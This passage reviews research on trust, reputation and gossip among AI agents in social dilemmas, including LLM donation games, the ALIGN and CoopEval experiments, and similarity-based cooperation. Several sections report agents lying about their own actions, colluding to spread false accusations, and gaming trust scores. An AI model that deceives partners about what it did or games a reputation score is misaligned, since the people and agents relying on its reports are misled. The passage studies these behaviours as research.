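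The thesis's scores for each pairing make the victory look smaller. In the first tournament, the trust agent had a win rate of 66%, compared with 60% for tit-for-tat, but both averaged 2.44 points. Both averaged well above 2.5 against the same three of their five opponents, and no player can average more than 1 against the fourth, Always Defect. If the thesis used the same 2.5 threshold for a win, as its figures suggest, the trust agent's lead came entirely from matches against the fifth, the random player. That player ignores what its opponent does, so doing well against it is not evidence of cooperation.

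In Chen's thesis, the trust agent's opponents had a reason to cooperate because they scored more when they did. Always Cooperate averaged 2.93 points against the trust agent, and Always Defect averaged 1.18. A player that cooperated at first and then defected for the rest of the match scored 1.64, and it scored slightly less against tit-for-tat, at 1.44. This is direct reciprocity in a favourable setting, because the partner can't leave and, with these payoffs, cooperation needs only two rounds on average to be worthwhile.

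### Leaving the module out

Chen and colleagues claim the module's main advantage is that it works without identities or messages, which anonymous game lobbies and peer-to-peer networks often lack. It also adds only a few numbers to an existing agent and leaves the agent's reward unchanged.

But an agent that can't tell who cheated it becomes less generous to everyone, as under the contagion strategy. This soon hurts the original cheat too in a tower of four, but in a market of thousands, nearly all the harm would fall on honest agents.

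Some developers may also choose not to install the module. Hammond and colleagues argue that when self-interested developers build their agents independently, a remedy that depends on every agent using the same learning algorithm is unlikely to help. All four agents in the Tower used the module. If one developer left it out, its agent might take 2 units whenever it could while the others kept taking 1. With the floors reshuffled each round, that agent would then average 1.75 units and the others 0.75 each.

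The others' trust would presumably fall, and they might start grabbing 2 units as well. Even then, the greedy agent would average 1 unit before any deaths, the same as under fair sharing. Only the greater risk of starving would make it worse off. The Tower tests don't show whether that risk is enough, and Chen's thesis leaves such mixed populations to future work. The Prisoner's Dilemma tournament did mix strategies, but only in pairs, where an agent always knows who cheated it.

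Developers would need to benefit individually from building trust into their agents. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2026) suggests how they might, using a model where trusting a partner means checking on it less often. Trusting and non-trusting strategies competed across all symmetric two-player social dilemmas. When checking was costly, trust allowed more cooperation in games with a strong temptation to defect. It also helped when agents sometimes made mistakes. A purchasing agent that inspects fewer parcels from a reliable supplier saves money even if no other agent does the same.

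### Trust that falls faster than it rises

Losing trust is a weak deterrent if a cheat can win it back quickly. *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) models relationships in which trust recovers slowly, and adds a limit on recovery. "Coopetition" means cooperating and competing with the same partner. The trust score in Coopetition-Gym is based on this model.

Each agent keeps a second number, R, for the damage to its partner's reputation. Trust can't rise above 1 − R. In an example on the project's documentation page, *Trust Dynamics*, a single violation cuts trust from 0.50 to 0.30 and raises R from 0 to 0.40. Trust then levels off at 0.60, even after 50 periods of cooperation.

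That example leaves out the model's rule for forgetting, under which R shrinks by 3% per period. After 50 periods without another violation, R would be about 0.09 and the limit on trust about 0.91. The equations therefore imply a very slow recovery, although according to the page even endless cooperation can't fully repair the damage. The difference hardly matters to a cheat that cares mainly about the next few deals.

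Pant and Yu ran the model with 78,125 combinations of settings. In the median case, after 35 periods of renewed cooperation, trust stood at 111% of its level before the violation. Trust would have kept growing without the violation, however, and the documentation puts the remaining shortfall at about 9%. They also report that trust recovered to at most 54% after severe violations. Trust typically fell three times as fast as it rose, though this largely reflects the rates Pant and Yu had put into the model.

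The documentation also compares two simple players. One cooperated by a random amount each time, averaging 47.7%, and ended with a trust score of 0.07. The other cooperated by the same amount every time, averaging 55%, and ended with a score of 0.99 and nearly three times the return. Decreases in trust outweigh increases, so an erratic agent loses trust. But an agent can earn almost complete trust with only moderate cooperation, as long as it never falls below the baseline its partner expects. An agent could try to exploit the score by finding that baseline and staying just above it.

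Trust affects behaviour in this model partly because Pant and Yu added a term to the agents' payoffs that makes it more rewarding to return a partner's cooperation when the agent trusts that partner. This changes the agents' objectives, and Hammond and colleagues are as doubtful about remedies that do so as they are about shared algorithms, for the same reason.

Pant and Yu also compared the model with the alliance between the carmakers Renault and Nissan from 1999 to 2025, and scored the match at 49 out of 60. They had adjusted the starting trust and the learning rates to fit this case, so the model can describe such a history but hasn't been shown to predict one. Renault and Nissan had also chosen to become partners, unlike strangers on a platform or rival AI developers.

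### Greedy fishing companies

Agents can fail to share a resource even if most of them are willing to hold back, because they hold back at different times. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes a simulation from the MIT Media Lab in which six identical agents ran fishing companies for 35 rounds. Every agent tried to maximise its own catch, and the fish reproduced slowly.

Chopra compared two ways of exchanging information. Under the first, which he calls A2A after Google's Agent2Agent protocol, agents told one another what they had decided and why. Under the second, the Ripple Effect Protocol, they also sent "sensitivities", statements of how their decisions would change if conditions changed. Software alongside each agent combined the sensitivities from that agent's neighbours into a few shared variables, which influenced the agent's next decision.

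Both groups overfished at first and reduced the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200. The A2A agents then cut back at different times, so whenever the stock began to recover, one of them fished it down again. The other group cut back together, and its stock recovered several times.

| Result | A2A | Ripple Effect Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Fish stock | 29 | 701 |
| Total catch | 3,454 | 4,480 |
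| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

Chopra gives neither the number of runs nor the spread of the results. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed paper on the protocol, reports a smaller effect. Its version of the simulation had 12 companies, eight seasons and five trials, and used Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model, for every agent. The protocol improved the paper's sustainability measure by 25% and kept the fish stock above the level the researchers considered viable for two seasons longer than A2A did, but the stock still collapsed.

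Neither simulation tests trust feedback, because the agents kept no score of one another's conduct. The results suggest that better-timed restraint can benefit even greedy agents if their signals are honest. But a company could announce that it will hold back if the others do, then send out all its boats. According to Chopra's article, the underlying paper covers adversarial behaviour, but the October 2025 version assumes that no agent is malicious and leaves false signals to future work. Trust feedback could provide a defence against false signals by recording which companies had acted as they signalled.

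## Language-model agents that share reputations and gossip

Simple agents like those in the Tower need a designer to decide in advance what counts as good conduct and how a score should change behaviour, but a language model can read a description of what another agent did and judge it for itself. Since 2024, researchers have put language-model agents into donation games and similar dilemmas to test whether they would use a shared record to cooperate, and how much help they needed.

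### Two early experiments

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a donation game. A donor could give away any share of what it owned, and the recipient got twice that amount. Every agent started with 10 units and wrote itself a one-sentence strategy. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The game then began again, for ten generations in all. No agent met the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity was impossible. The agents didn't know how many rounds there would be.

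Before each decision, the donor saw what the recipient had given the last time it was a donor, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. This is roughly the minimum a donor needs to distinguish a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations on average, groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and groups of GPT-4o agents became stingier. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation opened with a donation of 20%, and one from the tenth opened with 6%. The corresponding Claude strategies opened with 40% and 62%, and the later one had a special rule for partners that had given less than 24%.

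Even Claude's agents failed to build cooperation in two of their five runs. In the failed runs, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group has to start above some threshold of generosity for cooperation to develop, but five runs are far too few to locate such a threshold. Nowak and Sigmund's model has a similar threshold for the share of discriminators.

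When donors saw only one step of the record, cooperation increased less among Claude's agents, and Gemini's small gains disappeared. This fits the theory that agents have to know whom a partner refused, and why. Another possible explanation is that donors learn more from a longer record about how generous the whole group is.

In another version, donors could spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini's agents used this punishment in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. Claude's agents used it in only 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer on average. The threat alone may have helped them, but results varied so much between runs that the gain may have been luck.

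In all these runs, the program supplied the record. It was always accurate and cost nothing, and no agent could falsify it.

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) present RepuNet, a system in which agents write the reputation records themselves. After a deal, an agent describes its partner in words and adds a score between −1 and 1. It keeps a similar entry about itself, based on how others probably see it. If the deal pleased or annoyed the agent, it can gossip about the partner to another agent. Finally, it decides whether to keep the partner as a contact for future deals. The language model makes all these judgements without a formula.

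Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a resource-sharing scenario and an investment game. In all three, it sustained cooperation that otherwise broke down. Agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and isolated the exploitative ones. Removing any one component of RepuNet lowered cooperation.

The agents preferred to pass on praise, which may limit the effect of their gossip. In RepuNet, a listener can drop a contact because of gossip but can't add a stranger as a contact until the two have met. Praise for a stranger therefore has little immediate effect, while a warning about a current contact can prevent a loss.

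According to Zhu and colleagues, RepuNet's populations included altruistic agents from the start. These agents could supply the initial cooperation that a selfish population might never reach, so the experiments are better evidence that reputations can protect cooperation than that they can create it.

### Gossip among selfish agents

Zhu and colleagues designed ALIGN to work without either kind of help. Each agent's prompt describes it as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and tells it to pursue only its own payoff. In every encounter, one agent (the actor) decides whether to help its partner (the witness). The witness then posts a verdict to all the other agents (the audience) in one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical). Every message stays on a public log.

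The main test was a donation game in which helping cost 1 unit and gave the recipient 5. The discount factor was 0.99, far above the cost-to-benefit threshold of 0.2. Nine agents played 36 rounds. Each pair met once, and every agent had four chances to give and four to receive. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, which they class as four chat models and four reasoning models, and repeated each test with five random seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 appears in both classes because it can answer with or without a thinking phase.

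The table gives the percentage of turns in which donors helped.

| Model | Class | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, discount factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0 | 94 | 54 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | Reasoning | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
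| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0 | 98 | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0 | 73 | 0 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0 | 69 | 0 | 4 |

The reasoning models never helped without gossip, but they helped in 69% to 100% of turns once it was allowed, and no altruist had to start the cooperation. However, results varied a good deal around these averages. Qwen's 69% has a standard error of 24 percentage points, so some of its groups must have cooperated almost always and others hardly ever.

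Zhu and colleagues also built a small market of six sellers and six buyers. High-quality goods cost more to make, and buyers chose between a customised product priced at 3 and a standard one priced at 1. When all the agents ran on DeepSeek with thinking turned on, public reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%.

Buyers earned more with reviews under all eight models, but sellers earned less under four of them. Reviews led Kimi's sellers, for instance, to make high-quality goods 99% of the time, but its buyers chose the customised product only 38% of the time because they didn't trust the sellers enough to pay for it. A high-quality item costs 1 to make, so a seller earns nothing on it at the standard price. The average seller's reward fell from 1.05 to 0.76.

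ALIGN's agents also had some help. Their instructions mentioned that messages would stay on a public log and that future partners might act on them. The main runs also included a short lesson on checking whether a strategy is a subgame perfect equilibrium. Without the lesson, cooperation fell from 94% to 58% for LLaMA and from 73% to 46% for Kimi, but rose from 60% to 91% for Gemini. o4-mini and DeepSeek with thinking on both reached 100% without it, so the lesson can't explain their results.

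A bigger limitation is that the prompts described a game that would continue indefinitely, but it stopped after 36 rounds, because nine agents can form only 36 different pairs and no pair was allowed to meet twice. The experiment therefore measures how agents respond, over four decisions each, to being told that the game will continue. It can't show whether cooperation would survive hundreds of deals, during which mistakes and grudges could build up.

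Each group also seems to have consisted of copies of a single model. Zhu and colleagues report results for one model at a time and leave agents of differing capabilities to future work, and Vallinder and Hughes used one model in each run. Copies of the same model probably interpret a message the same way and expect the same response to it, which makes it easier for them to agree on what good conduct is. A real market would mix agents from several developers. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer the strongest available.

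### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) both found that models trained to reason before they answer tend to free-ride, which suggests that they make worse partners. The second paper used public goods games, where members of a group can pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing.

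Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives and aren't inherently less cooperative. Their best evidence comes from games in which cooperation isn't in a player's interest, such as those with a known last round. In these games the reasoning models almost always defected, as theory predicts, while GPT-4o Mini helped in 96% of turns.

When the discount factor was 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, three of the four reasoning models almost stopped helping. In its written justification for refusing, a DeepSeek agent with thinking on weighed the 1 unit it would save against a heavily discounted loss of reputation. At 0.5, above the threshold, the same model helped in 80% of turns and o4-mini in 97%.

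On this account, the free-riding that the 2025 papers reported could be a sensible response to games that don't reward contributors. In ALIGN's runs without gossip, the reasoning models never helped and GPT-4o Mini sometimes did, which is consistent with both views.

The figures support a narrower version of the claim. With gossip and a discount factor of 0.99, the reasoning models helped in 85% of turns on average and the chat models in 87%, so reasoning didn't make agents more cooperative when cooperation was in their interest. The two types of model differed mainly when it wasn't. With a known last round, the reasoning models helped in under 1% of turns on average and the chat models in about 38%.

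Even that difference may come more from the choice of models than from reasoning. DeepSeek is the only model in both classes. With thinking off, it helped in 0% of turns without gossip, 94% with gossip, and 0% again when the last round was known. Turning thinking on made a clear difference only at a discount factor of 0.1, where DeepSeek's helping fell from 27% to 0%. Kimi, which is also in the reasoning class, still helped in 52% of turns at that discount factor.

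The prompts also instructed every agent to maximise its own payoff, which is realistic for a purchasing agent whose owner wants the best possible deal. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a reasoning model would behave if its owner asked it to deal fairly.

If agents do follow incentives this closely, a platform can't rely on them to keep cooperating out of habit when reputation records are missing or in the weeks before an announced shutdown. Cooperation could be even harder to sustain in markets that mix different models, because in a game with a known end, an agent like o4-mini would presumably accept help from agents like GPT-4o Mini and give almost nothing back.

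### Cheats, liars and one-digit scores

Zhu and colleagues tested ALIGN against two kinds of attack. In the first, a single greedy agent always defected and never posted a message. The other agents criticised it publicly and helped it less as reports accumulated.

In the second attack, two agents always defected, praised each other and accused honest agents of defecting. With most of the models, the honest agents still earned more than the two attackers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking the gossip against their own experience. This check is limited because no agent meets the same attacker twice. But an agent that helped an attacker and then reads the attacker's public claim that it refused to help knows the attacker lied, and can discount the attacker's other posts.

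Both attacks are fairly weak. An agent that defects every time draws consistent complaints, since any honest partner can report it. A more capable attacker might behave well in most deals and cheat only when a lot is at stake, or help everyone and lie only in its messages. The donation game has only one stake size, so it can't test the first strategy, and the colluders never tried the second.

Agents that aren't attackers sometimes spread false reports too. One Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating just after that donor had refused to help it. A Qwen agent received help from a donor, then announced that the donor had defected and advised everyone to stop cooperating with that donor.

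False reports did more damage when donors could describe their own actions. In this version, the log held both the donor's and the recipient's accounts, and donors could lie. The table compares this version with ordinary gossip and with a version in which recipients could post only a 0 or a 1. All figures are percentages, and the third column shows how often donors told the truth about their own actions.

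| Model | Helping, ordinary gossip | Helping, with self-reports | Truthful self-reports | Helping, 0/1 scores with agreed meaning | Helping, 0/1 scores without agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 94 | 73 | 88 | 100 | 87 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 92 | 91 | 100 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 71 | 90 | 47 | 26 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94 | 15 | 15 | 81 | 10 |
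| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 20 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73 | 22 | 49 | 56 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 19 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation for most models, and it did for five of the eight. Cooperation largely or completely collapsed for the other three, LLaMA, Kimi and Qwen. One Qwen donor reasoned that nobody had a track record in the first round, so other agents wouldn't know which of two conflicting accounts to believe. It refused to help and claimed to have helped. When all the donors in a group reason like this, each saves 1 unit at a time but misses out on 5, so these models did worse by lying than they would have by cooperating honestly.

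The results for 0/1 scores don't clearly favour words over numbers. Zhu and colleagues argue that a binary signal can't replace open-ended gossip. Four models did about as well with 0/1 scores as with words, or slightly better, when all the agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. The other four did worse, but with five runs per model, none of these drops is much larger than its standard error.

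Giving the signals a shared meaning clearly mattered. Without one, o4-mini's rate of helping fell from 99% to 20%. One o4-mini donor explained that nobody had established how others would interpret the signals, so a good score might bring it nothing. The models learned what words mean in training, and the researchers acknowledge that ALIGN may depend on this. The lesson for a registry is that a one-digit score can work if its definition is clear to every agent that reads it.

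### How far gossip should travel

Every message in ALIGN reaches every agent. In a large market, agents would more likely hear from whoever is nearby or connected to them, and those connections would keep changing. Wu and Silva (2026) studied that situation in *Gossip Agents*, using simpler programs that learn by trial and error and exchange numbers instead of sentences.

Each agent rates every other agent between −1 and 1 and updates the rating after seeing good or bad conduct. It then replaces that rating with the average of the ratings from all agents within a set distance, including its own. For example, if three neighbours rate an agent at −1, 0 and 0.4, all three will rate it at −0.2 after talking. As agents move or change groups, they average with different neighbours, so a rating can spread to agents that never saw the original act.

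In the first test, 15 agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of the parts swap, in groups of five that changed every round. Agents without reputations learned to defect, while those with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds. How far gossip travelled hardly mattered. Wu and Silva suggest gossip had little effect because each agent sees four others act in every round, so it has soon seen most of the population act.

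The 95% is weaker evidence for trust feedback than it looks, because the program adds each agent's reputation directly to its reward. Among cooperators, an agent that always defects would have a reputation close to −1, and one that always cooperates would have a reputation close to 1. That difference is worth 2 points per round, which outweighs the 1 point gained by defecting. Agents would therefore learn to cooperate even if no agent treated defectors differently. The program also calculates reputations from the opinions of the whole population, whether or not the agents gossip.

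The second test, a game called Harvest, shows more about how the reach of gossip matters. Ten agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a patch empties and not at all once it is bare. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for a while. Without reputations, the agents stripped the patches and collected about 50 apples each, compared with more than 110 when they had reputations. The yield was highest when gossip reached everyone.

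However, the apples were less evenly distributed when gossip reached the whole population. This was possibly because everyone could recognise an agent with a bad reputation, so others kept removing it from play and it had little chance to repair that reputation. Local gossip kept most of the gain in sustainability without this loss of equality.

Wu and Silva assume that every agent passes on its true opinion. If one lies, simple averaging offers little protection, because the lie counts as much as an honest report. If three neighbours honestly rate an agent at 0.5 and a rival claims −1, the average drops to 0.125, and all four then pass that figure on to the next agents they meet.

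## Reputation compared with contracts, mediators and repeated play

The experiments with gossip and shared records compare having a reputation system with having none, so they can't show whether the same agents would do better under a different arrangement. Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to test this. It keeps the games and models fixed and changes only the rules around them, comparing reputation records with repeated play, mediators and contracts. All four can in theory support full cooperation among selfish agents (Theorem 1), but reputation ranked last in the tests.

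### How the comparison works

The six participants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told each of them to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels such as "A0", so that a model couldn't simply recognise the word "defect". Together they made more than 50,000 decisions, mostly in four social dilemmas:

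- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** this has the payoffs of the parts swap.
- **Public goods game:** three players each keep 1 unit or put it into a pot. The pot grows by half and all three share it equally, so each unit contributed returns only 0.5 to the contributor.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting by 1 always pays, until both prices reach 2.
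- **Trust game:** an investor decides whether to hand over more money to a partner whose business multiplies it. At the same time, the partner decides whether to share the returns.

Agents kept the same partners in repeated play but changed partners every round under reputation. In both cases, they saw the last three rounds of history, and the prompts gave an 80% chance of another round (δ = 0.8). At that δ, an agent that cheats in the Prisoner's Dilemma would gain 1 unit but lose about 1.95 units over three rounds of punishment, so three rounds of memory should be enough to deter cheating. To reduce the role of luck, Tewolde and colleagues ran 15 rounds every time and gave later rounds less weight.

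They tested two kinds of reputation record. The simpler one listed a partner's own recent games. The fuller one also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done in their own previous games, and so on. A norm such as Standing requires this information.

In the parts swap, a mediator could announce that it will deliver for both agents if both delegate their decisions to it, and that if only one does, it will cheat on that agent's behalf. If one agent delegates, the other earns 2 by delegating and at most 1 by acting alone. Delegating is never worse than cheating, whatever the other agent does.

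A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose whoever cheats must pay the other agent 2 units. An agent that cheats a partner who delivers then earns 3 − 2 = 1, and an agent that delivers to a partner who cheats earns 0 + 2 = 2. Delivering is better whatever the other agent does, even if the two never meet again.

The agents themselves wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, voted on the proposals, and played under the winning proposal. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

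### The results

Tewolde and colleagues rescale all payoffs so that 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The table uses this scale for each game separately and for the overall average.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
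| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repeated play | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Both kinds of record helped on average, but neither made any difference in the Traveler's Dilemma, where sellers kept undercutting each other.

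The trust game overstates how well reputation worked. The two players together earn 20 points if the investor hands over the money, even if the partner keeps everything, and 8 points otherwise. A high score therefore shows that investors handed over the money, but it doesn't show whether their partners shared the returns. Across the other three games, the simpler reputation record averages 0.21 and the fuller one 0.16, compared with 0.06 for no mechanism.

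### Why the records helped so little

The fuller record did worse overall, contrary to what theory suggests. Nearly two thirds of the gap comes from the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the history and the chance of another round, but only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. On the same scale, the scores were:

| Rounds of history | δ | Simpler record | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|
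| 2 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Two rounds of history worked better than three or four, but four did no worse than three. The fuller record beat the simpler one in two of the five settings. These results partly support the idea that models struggle with long histories, but they don't establish that more information always hurts.

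Agents punished defection much more reliably than they rewarded cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Agents have little reason to build a good record if it gets them treated worse than having no record.

Timing may instead explain the agents' apparent preference for partners with no history. Partners had no history only in the first round, before anyone had seen a defection. By the second round, agents had met some defectors and may have become more cautious with everyone. Introducing a newcomer late in the game would test whether agents prefer a blank record to a good one.

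The agents' written reasoning also suggests that they had trouble using the records. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the reasoning into 15 categories. Uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies appeared in 58% of the reasoning under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism, while reciprocity didn't appear at all. Agents also commonly justified cooperation by citing their own payoffs and what a rational opponent would do.

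In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde offers "strategic legibility" as a possible explanation. A contract states the new incentives, and with a mediator an agent only has to decide whether to delegate, but an agent reading a history has to work out what it predicts and how to respond. Tewolde adds that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting the histories. CoopEval didn't test either explanation.

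One of its side results suggests that legibility is only part of the problem. The researchers also ran a Stag Hunt, in which full cooperation is worth 5 points and nobody gains by cheating a cooperative partner. Agents averaged 4.96 with the simpler record and 4.89 with the fuller one, compared with 4.79 under repeated play, 4.71 with mediators, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 with no mechanism. The same histories that failed elsewhere were clear enough when agents needed only reassurance that their partners would cooperate. In Baumann's terms, the records seem to have solved the problem of fear but not that of greed.

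### When owners switch to models that earn more

Owners may replace a model that earns little with one that earns more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares of all six models and running for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, became a smaller share of the population. The average score rose to 0.992 with repeated play, 1.000 with mediators and 0.999 with contracts.

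These figures do not include reputation, because the calculation requires what each model earns against each possible set of opponents, and under reputation the opponents change every round. The finding that competition between models favours cooperation therefore does not cover reputation, the mechanism closest to trust feedback.

The public goods results give some reason to doubt that it would carry over. In the first round under reputation, every model except the two Geminis defected at least half the time. With the fuller record, Gemini with reasoning averaged 0.95 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.15. An owner who looked only at earnings would have replaced Gemini with Qwen. However, this is one game, and the earnings would change with the mix of models.

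The simulation also changes only how common each model is. The models don't learn new strategies, so even the near-perfect scores don't show how well a mechanism would work against an agent trained to exploit it.

### Why gossip worked better in ALIGN

With gossip, the reasoning models in ALIGN helped in 69% to 100% of turns. CoopEval's scores for reputation in the Prisoner's Dilemma correspond to cooperation in only about 40% of turns. The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

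| | ALIGN | CoopEval's reputation tests |
|---|---|---|
| What agents read | Recipients' verdicts in words | Past actions and points |
| Population | Apparently copies of one model | Different models together |
| Weight on the future | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Benefit of help relative to its cost | 5 to 1 | 2 to 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Decisions per agent | 4 as donor | 15 |

The two studies put different weights on the future (δ), but this probably isn't why their results differ. Both groups tested the effect of changing δ. Zhu and colleagues found that cooperation generally rose with δ, but o4-mini still helped almost every time when δ was 0.5. In CoopEval, raising δ from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the scores for both kinds of record. Tewolde and colleagues call this counterintuitive and don't explain it.

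There is partial evidence that verdicts in words work better than raw histories. Some of ALIGN's models cooperated far less when they had to use 0/1 scores with no agreed meaning. A verdict such as "this agent refused me for no reason" includes both a fact and a judgement, while CoopEval's agents saw raw histories and had to judge each case themselves. But nobody has tested either set of agents with both verdicts and raw histories.

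Raw histories sometimes work. The Claude agents in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment had only a plain record of past donations, and they cooperated more when it was longer. Each group contained only one model, so the mix of models in CoopEval may explain why raw histories failed there. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes recognised the best move but chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". After each such defection, other agents have to work out who was at fault. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents could undermine cooperation for everyone when partners keep changing. No experiment has yet varied only the mix of models, so this explanation remains conjecture.

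The size of the benefit may matter just as much. By Nowak and Sigmund's formula, the share of discriminators needed to beat defectors is 75% in CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma but only about 20% with ALIGN's costs, benefits and discount factor. The formula describes simple programs whose records everyone knows, so it gives only a rough idea of how much easier ALIGN's task was. Neither group varied the payoffs to test their effect.

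Zhu and colleagues also ran ALIGN in a version where both agents chose at the same time, as they do in the parts swap. DeepSeek with thinking enabled still cooperated in every turn, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation rate fell from 60% to 23%.

CoopEval's games were also longer, which gave mistakes more time to build up. The extra length can explain only part of the gap, because about 60% of the score comes from the first four rounds.

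### What contracts and mediators require

CoopEval's software enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost, and its mediators always followed their published plans. Both are hard to guarantee outside an experiment.

A contract needs someone who can find out what each agent did and collect payment from whoever owes it. If the battery firm can hide its rejects or ignore the bill, the contract has no effect. The payment must also be worth about as much to the receiver as it costs the payer, and Tewolde and colleagues note that it often isn't. A staked warrant makes the payment easier to collect, but someone still has to judge whether it is owed.

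A mediator needs even more trust, since agents let it decide for them. In the parts swap, it might be a warehouse that receives stock from both firms and decides what to ship. The firms would have to trust it to follow its plan, keep their information private and refuse bribes. A platform with such a mediator has already solved much of the trust problem.

A registry has no such power over the agents and only needs to observe and record. CoopEval's ranking therefore compares how well models use each mechanism when it works perfectly, and leaves out what it would take to run each one.

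Contracts and mediators also depend on agents that can design and use them well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. In the trust game, every model except Claude succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time in writing a contract that supported cooperation. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator had a good plan.

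Contract payments can also shift gains towards more capable agents. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if every agent had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude could be "overly nice" in these games. An owner whose agent accepts any contract it is offered might prefer a market without contracts.

Repeated play scored well above both kinds of reputation record, and it needs no enforcer or mediator. Where agents can choose their partners, a platform may gain more by helping them stay with good ones than by publishing histories for strangers. That advantage would disappear in markets where most deals are one-off.

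### Cooperating with similar agents

Some agents may be able to cooperate without a record of past conduct because they run on the same model or on models with similar reasoning. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave agents a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether such a score should matter. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes, and one agent's choice doesn't change what the other does. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what its choice reveals. An agent that delivers learns something about what a near-copy of itself will do.

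If the partner makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise cheats, delivering earns 2s on average and cheating earns 1, so delivering is better when s is above 0.5. This threshold is again c/b, with similarity in place of the chance of another round.

Six of the nine models behaved broadly in line with this reasoning. They always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but not at all at 100%.

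However, it made almost no difference whether the researchers said the score came from moral dilemmas, a personality test or an exam. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores supposedly based on dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma responded little to those, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. A cheat could exploit this by inventing a high score. Even an honest test score stays the same after an agent cheats, so unlike trust feedback, it gives the agent no reason to behave better next time.

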